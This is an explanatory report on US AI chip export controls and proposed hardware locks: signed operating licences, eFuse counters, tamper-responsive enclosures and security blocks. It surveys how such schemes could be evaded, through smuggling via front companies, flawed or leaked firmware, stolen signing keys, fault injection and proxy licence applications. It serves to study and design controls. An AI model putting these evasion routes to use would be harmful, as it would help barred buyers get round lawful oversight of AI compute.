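# Can AI chip licensing be evaded, and have AI chip export controls worked?

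## Export licences, operating licences and what a chip can prove

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get the government's permission before shipping the most powerful chips to certain countries and buyers, above all China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. BIS issued the first in October 2022. When it revised them a year later, it said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the aim was to restrict China's ability to obtain technology that would modernise its military.

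Some chips reach China despite export controls. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Partly because of such leaks, researchers have proposed moving some of the control into the hardware. A chip might not start until an authority activates it, or might stop when a digital licence expires, or might give evidence of its location. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes one such design. No government has yet imposed such a scheme on AI chips, so any judgement about how people would evade one has to rely on evidence from locks that companies have put on other devices,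 and from how resellers, cloud customers and front companies (firms that buy in their own name for someone who would be refused) have got around the export controls since 2022.

### From Nvidia to the user

An AI chip is a processor that does a vast number of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. Nvidia's AI chips developed from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which it released in 1999 for computer games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the company's turn to AI to 2012, when researchers in Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise objects in photographs. Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. Firms such as SK Hynix in South Korea supply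 the very fast memory placed beside the processor.

A server builder, such as Super Micro, Dell or Foxconn, typically mounts eight of these chips in a machine with ordinary processors, storage, networking and cooling. The finished server can weigh more than 100 kilograms and cost several hundred thousand dollars. The builder sells it to a cloud company, either directly or through a distributor and sometimes a reseller. The cloud company then rents out time on it to customers, who may be in another country and use the chips over the internet (remote access) without owning them.

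The supply chain has few firms at the top and many at the bottom. A handful of firms in a few allied countries can decide what goes into every advanced chip, which is why proposals for on-chip controls look feasible. Further down the chain, Nvidia may know the server builder well and the distributor a little, but rely on what others tell it about everyone else. The chips also usually cross the border inside whole servers, as Huang's remark about computers implies.

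### The rules since October 2022

The October 2022 rule required a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on both calculating speed and how fast they could pass data to one another. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for the Chinese market that passed data to one another more slowly and so fell outside the rule. Chinese firms legally bought them in large numbers.

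In October 2023 BIS dropped the communication limit and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. The main threshold is 4,800. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, scores a little under 16,000. (Researchers now often count computing power in H100-equivalents.) The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries that US officials suspected of passing chips on to China, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). And it covered any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, wherever that buyer operates, so an exporter needs a licence to sell to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore.

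The most ambitious version was the "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025, issued in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for allies and for small orders. It took effect on 13 January, with compliance generally due on 15 May, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) by the law firm Hogan Lovells. In the same week BIS issued a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was controlled.

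In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would write a replacement. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule only on 19 November 2026, according to another law firm's note, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), although people usually call the 2025 announcement the rule's withdrawal. In the eighteen months between, exporters had some reason to be unsure which older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that one of these, the 2023 requirement, still covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reported. An exporter therefore cannot rely on the buyer's address alone, a point that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*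 makes with Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates as its examples.

The November 2026 rule, now in force, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer has a US headquarters or parent. It also covers remote access. Anywhere in the world, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing (the output of about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS has loosened one restriction on sales to China itself. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, it now reviews applications for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case instead of presuming refusal.

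### What BIS checks before and after a sale

The seller does most of the checking. Before shipping a chip, an exporter works out whether it exceeds the threshold, where it is going and who controls the buyer, and checks the names against the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations. BIS also publishes a list of warning signs for sellers. CyberScoop reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that the new rule requires data centres and chip factories, as well as exporters, to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners.

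When a sale does need permission, the exporter applies to BIS. The now-defunct *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives a fair idea of what BIS asks. For certain chips below the top class, an exporter had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping to China. The notice covered the chip's performance and memory speed, how its maker marketed it, what approvals the same user had received in the past twelve months, and whether the chips would go into a cluster that outsiders could use through the cloud. For top-class chips going to close allies, the buyer signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass them to prohibited users. These questions are sensible, but the people answering them want the sale to go through.

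BIS never reviewed many sales. With the diffusion rule unenforced, an exporter could in practice ship without a licence to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent, and the seller's own diligence was the only check on whether that company was what it seemed. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, prepared for the Senate committee hearing, Huang (2026) described a global team at Nvidia that evaluates sales and looks for red flags, and a technology called Fleet Intelligence for detecting smuggling. He also conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone. This is the company's own account, and it includes no figures on how many sales the team has refused.

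There is much less oversight after the sale. BIS can send officers to inspect the machines, but otherwise depends on reports and tips. In December 2024, CNAS wrote that neither exporters nor Commerce officials had a reliable way to know who held AI chips once they had left the country. Its working paper cites a reported case in which a smuggler used a shell company in Malaysia and installed 2,400 chips in a local data centre, so that inspectors would find them there, before sending them on to China. According to the paper, setting up a shell company takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, while exposing one and adding it to the Entity List can take years.

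### Three permissions

Discussions of "chip licensing" tend to run together three permissions that have little in common beyond the word.

| Permission | What it decides | Who or what enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export licence | Whether a seller may ship the chip to a named buyer or country | Customs officers, investigators and courts |
| Activation certificate | Whether the chip may start, once, when an approved owner first installs it | The chip |
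| Operating licence | Whether the chip may go on computing | The chip, each time a licence runs out |

An export licence is a legal document, and a chip works equally well without one. Activation certificates and operating licences are signed digital messages, and a suitably built chip would not work without them. With an activation certificate, the authority can refuse only once, at installation, and after that the chip works for anyone who obtains it. An operating licence lasts for a set time, called the renewal period, and the authority can refuse each time the chip needs a new one. In the variant called offline licensing, each licence covers a fixed amount of computing, and the chip slows down or stops when it has used that up.

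As of 9 December 2026, only the export licence had legal force for AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a related bill to make exported chips easier to trace, was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass it within days. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic on-site audits would count as one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the other main options as signed statements from companies and signals that show a chip's location. These mechanisms are for finding out where a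 chip is, and a chip that failed the check would keep running.

Operating licences exist in commerce, where some firms can switch off particular features of a chip remotely. The January 2024 CNAS report suggested using an update to a chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it, to tie an early version to the terms of an export licence. A buyer who broke the promise not to resell would then lose the use of the chip. But the chip stops working only if the authority refuses to renew the operating licence, which it does only if it has learnt that the chip changed hands. How it would learn this depends on what a chip can prove about itself.

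### A chip answers a challenge

A digital signature uses a pair of matching numbers, a private key and a public key. Whoever holds the private key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A chip maker can have each chip hold its own private key, called the device key, and keep a list of the matching public keys.

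Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur has bought a chip with serial number 5021, and the maker wants to use its server to check on the chip.

1. The server sends the chip a random number *r* that it has never used before.
2. The chip computes *h*, a short fingerprint of its own firmware. Changing a single bit of the firmware would change the fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the two together with its device key *k*, giving *s* = Sign(*k*, *r* and *h*), and returns *h* and *s*.
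4. The server looks up the public key for 5021, checks that *s* fits *r* and *h*, and compares *h* with the fingerprint of the approved firmware.

If everything matches, the answer came from something holding 5021's key and was produced after the server generated *r*, since a recording of an older answer would contain the wrong number. If the part of the chip that took the fingerprint can also be trusted, the answer shows which firmware the chip was running. This kind of signed answer is called an attestation. Google already uses attestation to verify that chips in its own data centres have not been tampered with.

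Firmware and operating licences use the same mathematics in the other direction, with the chip checking signatures instead of making them. The maker signs the firmware, and the chip, which holds the maker's public key, refuses to load anything else. An authority would likewise sign a message allowing chip 5021 to do a set amount of further work, and the chip would check it. Stealing the authority's signing key would be worse than extracting one device key, because the thief could write licences for every chip rather than impersonate one.

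Now suppose the cloud company sells the server to a firm in Shenzhen. The maker's server sends a fresh number, chip 5021 signs it, and every check passes exactly as before. Nothing in the calculation refers to an owner. **A signature identifies a chip. It does not identify the person who owns it or the person using it.** If the company keeps the server in Kuala Lumpur and rents it to the firm in Shenzhen, even the chip's location stays the same. (The time a chip takes to reply does put a limit on how far away it can be, which is the basis of location verification, but that too is a fact about the chip.)

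Linking a chip to its owner requires a register. The January report by CNAS acknowledges that on-chip mechanisms would need a way to track ownership and some form of inspection. A register records what people tell the registrar, so a front company that can pass an exporter's checks can presumably also register as a chip's owner, then apply for activation or renewal on behalf of someone who could not pass those checks. More elaborate attestation would help with a different problem. The report describes chips that could prove how much computing a training run used, or which data it used, without exposing the data, but this proof would not identify who ordered the run.

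The device key also may not stay secret. Commercial versions of these mechanisms mostly do not have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, but a smuggler's customer may be one. The report estimated that leading firms could adequately harden the mechanisms in 18 months to four years.

### What it would mean for the controls to work

People who disagree about whether the export controls have worked are often answering different questions. The simplest is whether fewer chips arrive. The second is whether the chips that do arrive cost more or come later, because smugglers charge a premium and shipments take detours. The third is whether the targeted country's AI is weaker than it would have been without them.

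Export controls can succeed by one measure and fail by another. If a Chinese company gets every chip it wants but pays one and a half times the price, the controls have raised the price without keeping chips out. If far fewer chips enter China but its companies rent the same number in Malaysia, the controls appear to have kept chips out, but Chinese AI may be no weaker. Chinese-made chips can also fill part of the gap, and the controls give Chinese buyers a reason to pay for them.

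BIS seems to care most about the third. Its November 2026 rule, as CyberScoop quotes it, aims to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. This is also the hardest to measure. Investigators can count seized servers, and reporters can ask dealers for prices, but nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls. CNAS argued in a December 2024 paper that better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware that any given capability requires, so a control that held China to the same amount of computing power every year would delay that capability without preventing it.

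## A chip that stops unless its licence is renewed

An operating licence lets an authority change its mind after a chip has shipped. Two think tanks described the idea separately in January 2024. CNAS proposed a "security module", a small protected circuit on every high-end AI chip, which would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and a licence that the maker or a regulator renewed periodically. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation divided the problem into three parts: the licence, a meter that tracks how much of it the chip has used, and an action that slows or stops the chip when the licence is used up. Later work mostly follows this division, including *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

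Both think tanks covered several mechanisms and left much of the engineering of this one unresolved. A few months later, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) described the simplest version that might run on existing chips with only a firmware update. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version would take six, and chips already in use could have it within a year.

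### What happens inside the chip

A licence in this design is a small file containing one chip's identity number, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles, and the regulator's signature over all three. A clock cycle is one tick of the internal clock that paces a chip's work. Petrie meters cycles rather than calculations or electricity because every AI chip already counts its cycles, and they correspond closely to running time, which is easy to write rules about.

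The chip then does the following.

1. When it starts, it checks that its firmware carries the maker's signature, and looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It accepts the licence only if the identity number matches its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance makes sense (it is not negative, for instance), and the signature fits the regulator's public key. That key sits inside the signed firmware, so an owner cannot swap it for another.
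3. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally.
5. The meter counts down with every cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

None of this requires an internet connection. The owner of an isolated data centre could email a list of identity numbers to the regulator and carry the licences in by hand.

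Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip that runs at about 1.7 billion cycles per second uses that up in

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

If the owner of chip 5021 in Kuala Lumpur loads a licence on Monday morning and sells the server to a firm in Shenzhen the same day, the chip halts within a week, or earlier if anyone switches it off on the way. After that it is useless unless the regulator signs another licence, which could happen if someone keeps applying in the old owner's name.

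### Sixty bits for five years

Step 4 is harder than it looks because the chip must keep its record of used licences in memory that its owner cannot rewrite. Ordinary flash memory would not work, because the owner could restore an earlier copy and a used licence would then look unused.

Petrie suggests using eFuses, microscopic links that a chip can blow but not repair. Many chips already use eFuses to record the oldest firmware version they may run. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses, and each new licence uses up at least one.

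If a chip has 60 fuses to spare and should last five years, each licence has to last a month, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ cycles. Week-long licences like the sample would need roughly 270 fuses.

Power cuts make this worse. In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence, because saving what remains would require secure memory that the chip can rewrite. The fuse used to record that licence has already blown. If a chip with month-long licences loses power at random about once a month, its average licence lasts only 0.63 months, and its 60 fuses run out in a little over three years. The chip then cannot record another licence and permanently stops working, even if its owner has done nothing wrong. The regulator could avoid this by making licences longer still.

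A long renewal period matters much more in an emergency than in a smuggling case, where most of the delay comes from detecting the diversion. If a new kind of AI model were found to be dangerous, chips with monthly licences could keep running for up to a month after the authority decided to stop them. If BIS learns of a diversion a year after it happened, the new owner gets at most thirteen months of computing with monthly licences, and a little over twelve with weekly ones.

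For chips without suitable memory, Petrie describes a variant in which the chip generates a request containing a random number at each start-up. The owner forwards the request to the regulator, the regulator signs it, and the chip accepts only an answer to the request it has just made. This is the challenge from the previous section with the roles reversed. An old answer never matches a new request, so the chip does not need to record past answers, and the regulator can make the renewal period as short as it likes. The regulator also cannot sign answers in advance, because the chip has not yet generated the random number.

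The variant makes owners more dependent on the regulator. After a power cut, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have to send 10,000 requests and wait for the answers before it could compute anything. Petrie proposes that the regulator immediately sign requests from pre-approved chips. That would presumably work, but nobody would review those requests.

### One flaw, thousands of chips

Petrie thinks the most important attacks to stop are those that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. That seems right for export controls, because a laboratory that spends months unlocking one chip gains only that chip, while frontier AI companies typically train their systems on a great many. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example.

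| Class of attack | Main defence in Petrie's paper | Cost of repeating it on thousands of chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered firmware, or an old version without the licence check | Signature check at start-up, plus a one-way record of the oldest version allowed | Low, if any signed version has a flaw |
| Using one licence many times | One-way record of used licences, or a fresh request each time | Low, if owners can rewrite the record |
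| Using one licence on many chips by copying a chip's identity | An identity number that owners cannot change | Low, if software can change the number |
| A leaked signing key | Several regulators must sign each licence | Close to nothing |
| Stockpiling licences | Proof that the chip has used its old licences before it gets new ones | Low, but saving licences means leaving chips idle |
| Tampering with the meter | Several meters, and loss of the remaining allowance if they disagree | High, if it takes physical work on each chip |
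| Avoiding the usage checks or disabling the halt | Tying the checks to operations that the chip constantly needs | Depends on whether the weakness is in firmware or wiring |

The firmware is probably the weakest point. Once the one-way version record has moved to version 12, the chip will never again load version 11. But if version 12 has a flaw that lets the chip skip the licence check, owners can exploit it indefinitely on any chip whose record is still at 12. The regulator can tell owners to install version 13, and can refuse new licences to anyone whose chip does not prove, by attestation, that its record has moved. Honest owners will comply, but withholding licences won't deter an owner who is exploiting the flaw, because that owner no longer needs them.

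A stolen signing key is worse, because the thief doesn't need to find a flaw. The chip maker's key is at risk as well as the regulator's, since a thief could use it to sign firmware that never checks for a licence. A bribed employee could misuse either key. Petrie suggests that several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, should have to sign each licence. The chip maker could distribute licences but should not decide who gets them, since it might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which adapts offline licensing to control AI agents, similarly concludes that whoever holds the signing key in effect governs the system, whatever the rules say about who is in charge.

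Physical attacks are harder to spread. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that electrical interference during start-up can make an unprotected chip's signature check pass when it should fail. A common defence is to run the check several times and compare the results. Petrie (2024) accepts that a firmware scheme on today's hardware is open to such attacks, and relies on them being expensive and unreliable across thousands of chips.

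Petrie's conclusion is fairly optimistic. A product document suggests that the H100 already has signed firmware, a version ratchet and the secure memory that the ratchet needs, though it doesn't show how much of that memory is free. To find the remaining flaws, Petrie wants to have independent researchers attack the design before anyone relies on it, and to offer a bounty to those who report problems privately.

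### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has tried something similar. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers, it released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on such cards. Petrie mentions the limiter as a precedent and expects offline licensing to be simpler to build because it does not have to detect what the chip is being used for.

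The limiter lasted less than a month. In March, Nvidia sent developers and Windows testers a driver (the software through which a computer operates the card) that lacked part of the limiting code, according to *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021). The cards accepted the driver because it had Nvidia's own signature, and they mined at full speed. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating and had no expiry date. Nvidia had used several layers of defence, and this one mistaken release removed most of the protection they gave on Windows machines, though some checks still worked, such as one on how the card was connected to the computer.

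Nvidia fixed the problem only for new cards. From mid-May, new RTX 3060s required a more recent driver, but cards that people already owned would still run the faulty one. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had enforced the requirement by blowing an eFuse or two at the factory, the same one-way mechanism that Petrie's design relies on.

Outsiders then attacked the limiter itself. By August 2021 the mining company NiceHash had software that restored 70% of a limited card's mining speed, according to TechPowerUp. In May 2022 it released a version that restored full speed on many cards. Testers measured an RTX 3080 Ti at 117 million hashes (mining attempts) per second, up from 85–88 million, though PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* noted that some owners of other cards saw no gain. A few weeks later NiceHash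 also reached 90% of full speed on cards with the newest version of the limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

The limiter had to detect mining from the way a program behaved, and a program can presumably be rewritten to behave differently. An operating licence would avoid this weakness because the chip would stop all work, whatever the program. It would still be just as vulnerable to a mistake like the one in March, because a signature check guarantees that firmware comes from the maker but gives no protection when the maker signs the wrong thing. Hackers also target the maker's secrets. TechPowerUp reported that hackers who had broken into Nvidia were threatening to publish driver code, firmware and a way around the limiter.

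The people who beat the limiter stood to earn about five dollars a day per card, going by Smith's estimate for an unlocked RTX 3060 in March 2021. A company with thousands of locked AI chips, in servers that cost several hundred thousand dollars each, would have far more reason to try and could afford better engineers. Still, the full unlock came more than a year after the limiter's launch. Delaying a smuggler's customer by a year would be useful because AI chips lose their value quickly.

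### Who is attacking

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed dozens of ways governments could check on one another's AI projects, and rated firmware licences on current chips "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". They also doubted that the H100's version ratchet was secure enough, and thought new chips might be necessary. They assumed the attackers would be the most capable governments, with physical access to the chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on evasion. Petrie claims only that the scheme would make workarounds unreliable or very expensive. The two papers disagree more about who the attacker will be than about the technology.

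CNAS's report distinguishes three settings, and O'Gara and colleagues use the same ones. In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be caught. In a *covertly adversarial* setting, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an *openly adversarial* setting, they will spend a great deal and do not care whether they are caught.

A smuggled chip can pass through all of these settings. The cloud company in Kuala Lumpur risks losing its business if an inspector finds a workshop for modifying chips on its premises. Once the server is in Shenzhen, no American inspector will visit. The new owner can take its time and ruin a few dozen chips while learning how to unlock the rest, and a large buyer might get help from the Chinese state. An export control lock therefore has to work in the openly adversarial setting, for which firmware licences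 are least suited.

The security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024) assessed the CNAS and RAND proposals more harshly, comparing them to digital rights management, the software locks that publishers put on films and games. In both cases the lock has to withstand attack by the device's owner. Rohlf assumed that a government could extract the firmware and search it for flaws, and would also try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. If it found one flaw common to every chip, it could unlock each additional chip with very little effort. For a lock to have lasting value, Rohlf argued, an attacker should at least have to repeat the work for each chip, for example by extracting a different secret from every one.

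Rohlf conceded that the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the phone's keys, had resisted attack well, but argued that a government would invest much more in defeating export controls than anyone invests in unlocking iPhones. This is a fair point about motive. The Secure Enclave's record also suggests that separate, simple security hardware is more likely to hold up than firmware on a large and complicated chip.

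*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains why that might be so. AI chip designers want a fast chip and an early release, and better security can mean delaying or replacing the whole chip. The paper expects on-chip mechanisms, especially the more complex ones, to have "irreparable design flaws" unless there is a major effort to prevent them, and it suggests putting the checking in separate hardware. It allows that existing mechanisms might turn out to be secure enough, though nobody outside the chip companies seems to know whether they are.

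### Chips that show tampering, and chips that destroy themselves

One answer to these critics is to combine firmware licences with security cameras or other ways of revealing tampering, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. A more ambitious family of designs is called flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the idea, starts from the premise that governments can impose safety rules on AI only if they can be sure that no credible attempt to evade them would succeed.

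A flexHEG system has two main parts. The first is a small extra processor that monitors the AI chip's activity and checks it against a set of rules, which an agreed group of parties can update. One rule could be that the licence must be renewed. Because this processor is much simpler than the AI chip, its makers could publish the design for outsiders to inspect without giving away trade secrets. The second part is a secure enclosure around the processor and the AI chip.

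The enclosure can be *tamper-evident* or *tamper-responsive*. A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see afterwards that someone has opened it, but does not stop them. A tamper-responsive one detects an attempt to open it and either wipes the keys that the chip needs to start or destroys the chip. O'Gara and colleagues list ways to destroy the chip, including blowing fuses, releasing acid, and burning it with a thin reactive coating.

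Tamper-evident enclosures are cheaper and closer to being ready. They probably need no battery, and Petrie and Aarne propose borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear materials. People have broken some of the older nuclear seals, but breaking the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed would be much harder. These enclosures only work if an inspector comes to check them, so they could deter the cloud company in Kuala Lumpur but not the firm in Shenzhen. Once chips have been smuggled out, only tamper-responsive enclosures add much protection.

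Such devices exist on a small scale. IBM and Private Machines sell security processors of the kind banks use to guard their cryptographic keys, and these have the highest US government rating for physical protection. Petrie and Aarne know of no publicly known break of the current models, though someone did break an older IBM model. They say it is unclear how well the current models would withstand an attack by a state.

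Protecting AI chips this way raises problems that security processors don't have. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. An enclosure has to release that heat without giving tools a way in. It also makes repairs harder. If its sensors need electricity, it may not detect tampering while unplugged, so it needs a battery that lasts through shipping and storage.

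False alarms could be the most expensive problem. If each enclosure wrongly detected tampering once in a hundred years, a data centre with 10,000 of them would have about a hundred false alarms a year, and each might destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. Designers can make the sensors less sensitive, but that makes real tampering harder to detect. A tamper response that wipes keys the maker can restore would do less damage than one that destroys the chip, although somebody would then have to decide whose keys to restore.

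Attackers' tools and methods are also improving. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the electron microscopes that can image a chip's circuits are getting cheaper, and researchers keep finding new ways to infer secrets from a device's power use and other physical signals.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie has since proposed a different way to make attackers repeat their work for every chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) concedes that firmware designs may have single points of failure that a sophisticated physical attack could exploit, and proposes using thousands of locks instead of one.

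Each lock is a circuit called a security block, which controls an essential job such as routing data. When the chip powers up, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number, waits for a signed licence that matches it, and works only while it has allowance left. This is the fresh-request variant of the 2024 design, built into the hardware and repeated across the chip. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

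Disabling a single block doesn't help an attacker, because the others still don't work and the chip's results come out wrong. To use the chip, an attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. On the most advanced chips, these circuits are smaller than most common editing tools can resolve. The blocks also contain no secrets to steal, because checking a signature requires only the public key, which the factory builds into the circuit.

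This meets Rohlf's demand where physical attacks are concerned, but not necessarily for logical ones, because ten thousand copies of a flawed circuit all share the same flaw. Petrie therefore suggests putting several independently designed kinds of block on each chip. Some would use a counter instead of random numbers, and would need about 2,000 one-way bits for daily licences over five years (the 2024 design was limited to whatever bits were spare). Others would use different cryptography, in case someone breaks the usual kind.

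The signing keys are still as exposed to theft as before. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does not unlock every chip. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys, all the chips that depended on them would stop permanently. Owners might reasonably worry about this, and about a foreign government deliberately stopping their chips. Keeping backups in several places makes it less likely that every copy will be destroyed, but it also gives thieves more places to steal the keys from.

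Some data centre owners keep their chips off the internet for security, and they may also object to the renewal requests. A thousand or so blocks, each with its own random number, produce about ten kilobytes of data that must leave the building at every renewal, and an owner cannot easily tell whether those random-looking numbers contain other information.

### What anyone has built

Intel On Demand is the closest product on the market to an operating licence. Customers buy licences to unlock extra functions on processors they already have. It shows that the licensing mechanism works when most customers would rather pay Intel than attack the chip.

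In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use. On-chip metering, which any licence with a usage allowance depends on, fell into the second-lowest category: plausible, but without a working prototype. Current chips do have performance counters that a licence scheme could use, and this would be the cheapest way to start. But engineers designed those counters for finding faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined attacker. They might be enough for cooperative domestic companies. Ansari argues that international agreements should rely on evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because making chips completely tamper-proof is unrealistic. That standard suits a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but it would help little with smuggled chips.

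Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype, which measures a chip's power use in detail. These measurements can be used to check what the chip has been doing, but not to stop it.

Engineers at Princeton tested ways to slow a chip down by degrees, mainly by restricting its fast internal memory (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*). In a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, cutting one of the restricted resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. The extra circuitry was negligible. Some restrictions mainly slowed the stage in which a language model reads its prompt, and others the stage in which it writes the answer. An expired licence could therefore slow a chip instead of stopping it, and a mistake by the regulator would do the owner less harm.

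The simulation doesn't show whether the mechanism is secure, however, because Ma and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the hardware on the chip, which a smuggler's customer would try to do. They wrote in July 2026 that proposals for enforcement were still largely policy ideas rather than designs someone could build. More than two years earlier, Petrie had suggested that a firmware version might take one year.

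Even a perfect design would take time to have an effect, because it has to go into new chips and those chips have to replace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding built-in hardware to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the previous generation would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chip makers started now, chips without the lock would stop being useful for frontier AI between mid-2030 and late 2034. Until then, as Rohlf pointed out, anyone who wants to avoid the lock can look for a chip without one.

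## Resale and proxy applications under an activation or renewal scheme

Even if every AI chip had a lock that nobody could break, a barred user could still get working chips if an acceptable party applied for the licences on their behalf. Such a request is a proxy application, and it can succeed while every chip, key and signature works as designed. Petrie acknowledged this route when presenting the firmware design, noting that smugglers would have to send the regulator false licence applications.

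Suppose the cloud company in Kuala Lumpur passes every check and buys 10,000 chips for about $250 million. A firm in Shenzhen that could never get approval wants to use them. The firm could buy the chips once they are running, or buy them and pay the seller to keep renewing their licences. It could instead set up its own front company. Or it could rent the chips and leave them in Kuala Lumpur.

### Resale after activation

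Under a one-time activation scheme, the authority checks a cloud company and signs 10,000 certificates that activate its chips. Three months later, the company ships the chips to Shenzhen. The authority doesn't see this because the chips never need to contact it again, and its records still list all 10,000 under an approved owner.

A central register of chip owners might help. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed that owners report to one whenever they resell, destroy or lose a chip, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would hold the last recorded owner responsible for any chip that goes astray. This would give an established cloud company good reason to be careful about its buyers, but it would do much less to deter a company that was set up for a single deal and can close once the deal is done.

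The authority would probably learn of the diversion from a visit to the data centre or a tip from someone in the freight business. By then it can act only against the people and companies involved, while the chips keep working in Shenzhen until they wear out. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia and the server builder are not liable for a later resale unless they knew that the buyer meant to divert the chips. The cloud company is liable, even though it is foreign, because US export law still applies to the chips after they leave the country. BIS can fine the company on its own authority, but putting its directors on trial requires an indictment and an extradition.

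Activation protects chips on their way to the first owner. A thief who steals 10,000 chips from a warehouse can't start them. Other schemes have a gap here, because location checks reveal little until somebody has installed the chips and connected them to a network, as Avellar and Grunewald point out.

### Resale while the seller goes on renewing

Now suppose the chips need a new operating licence every month. The company sells them to Shenzhen as before, but keeps applying for licences in its own name. Each month it sends the authority the 10,000 chips' identity numbers, receives the licences and forwards them to Shenzhen. An offline licence is tied to a chip, not a location, so it works just as well there.

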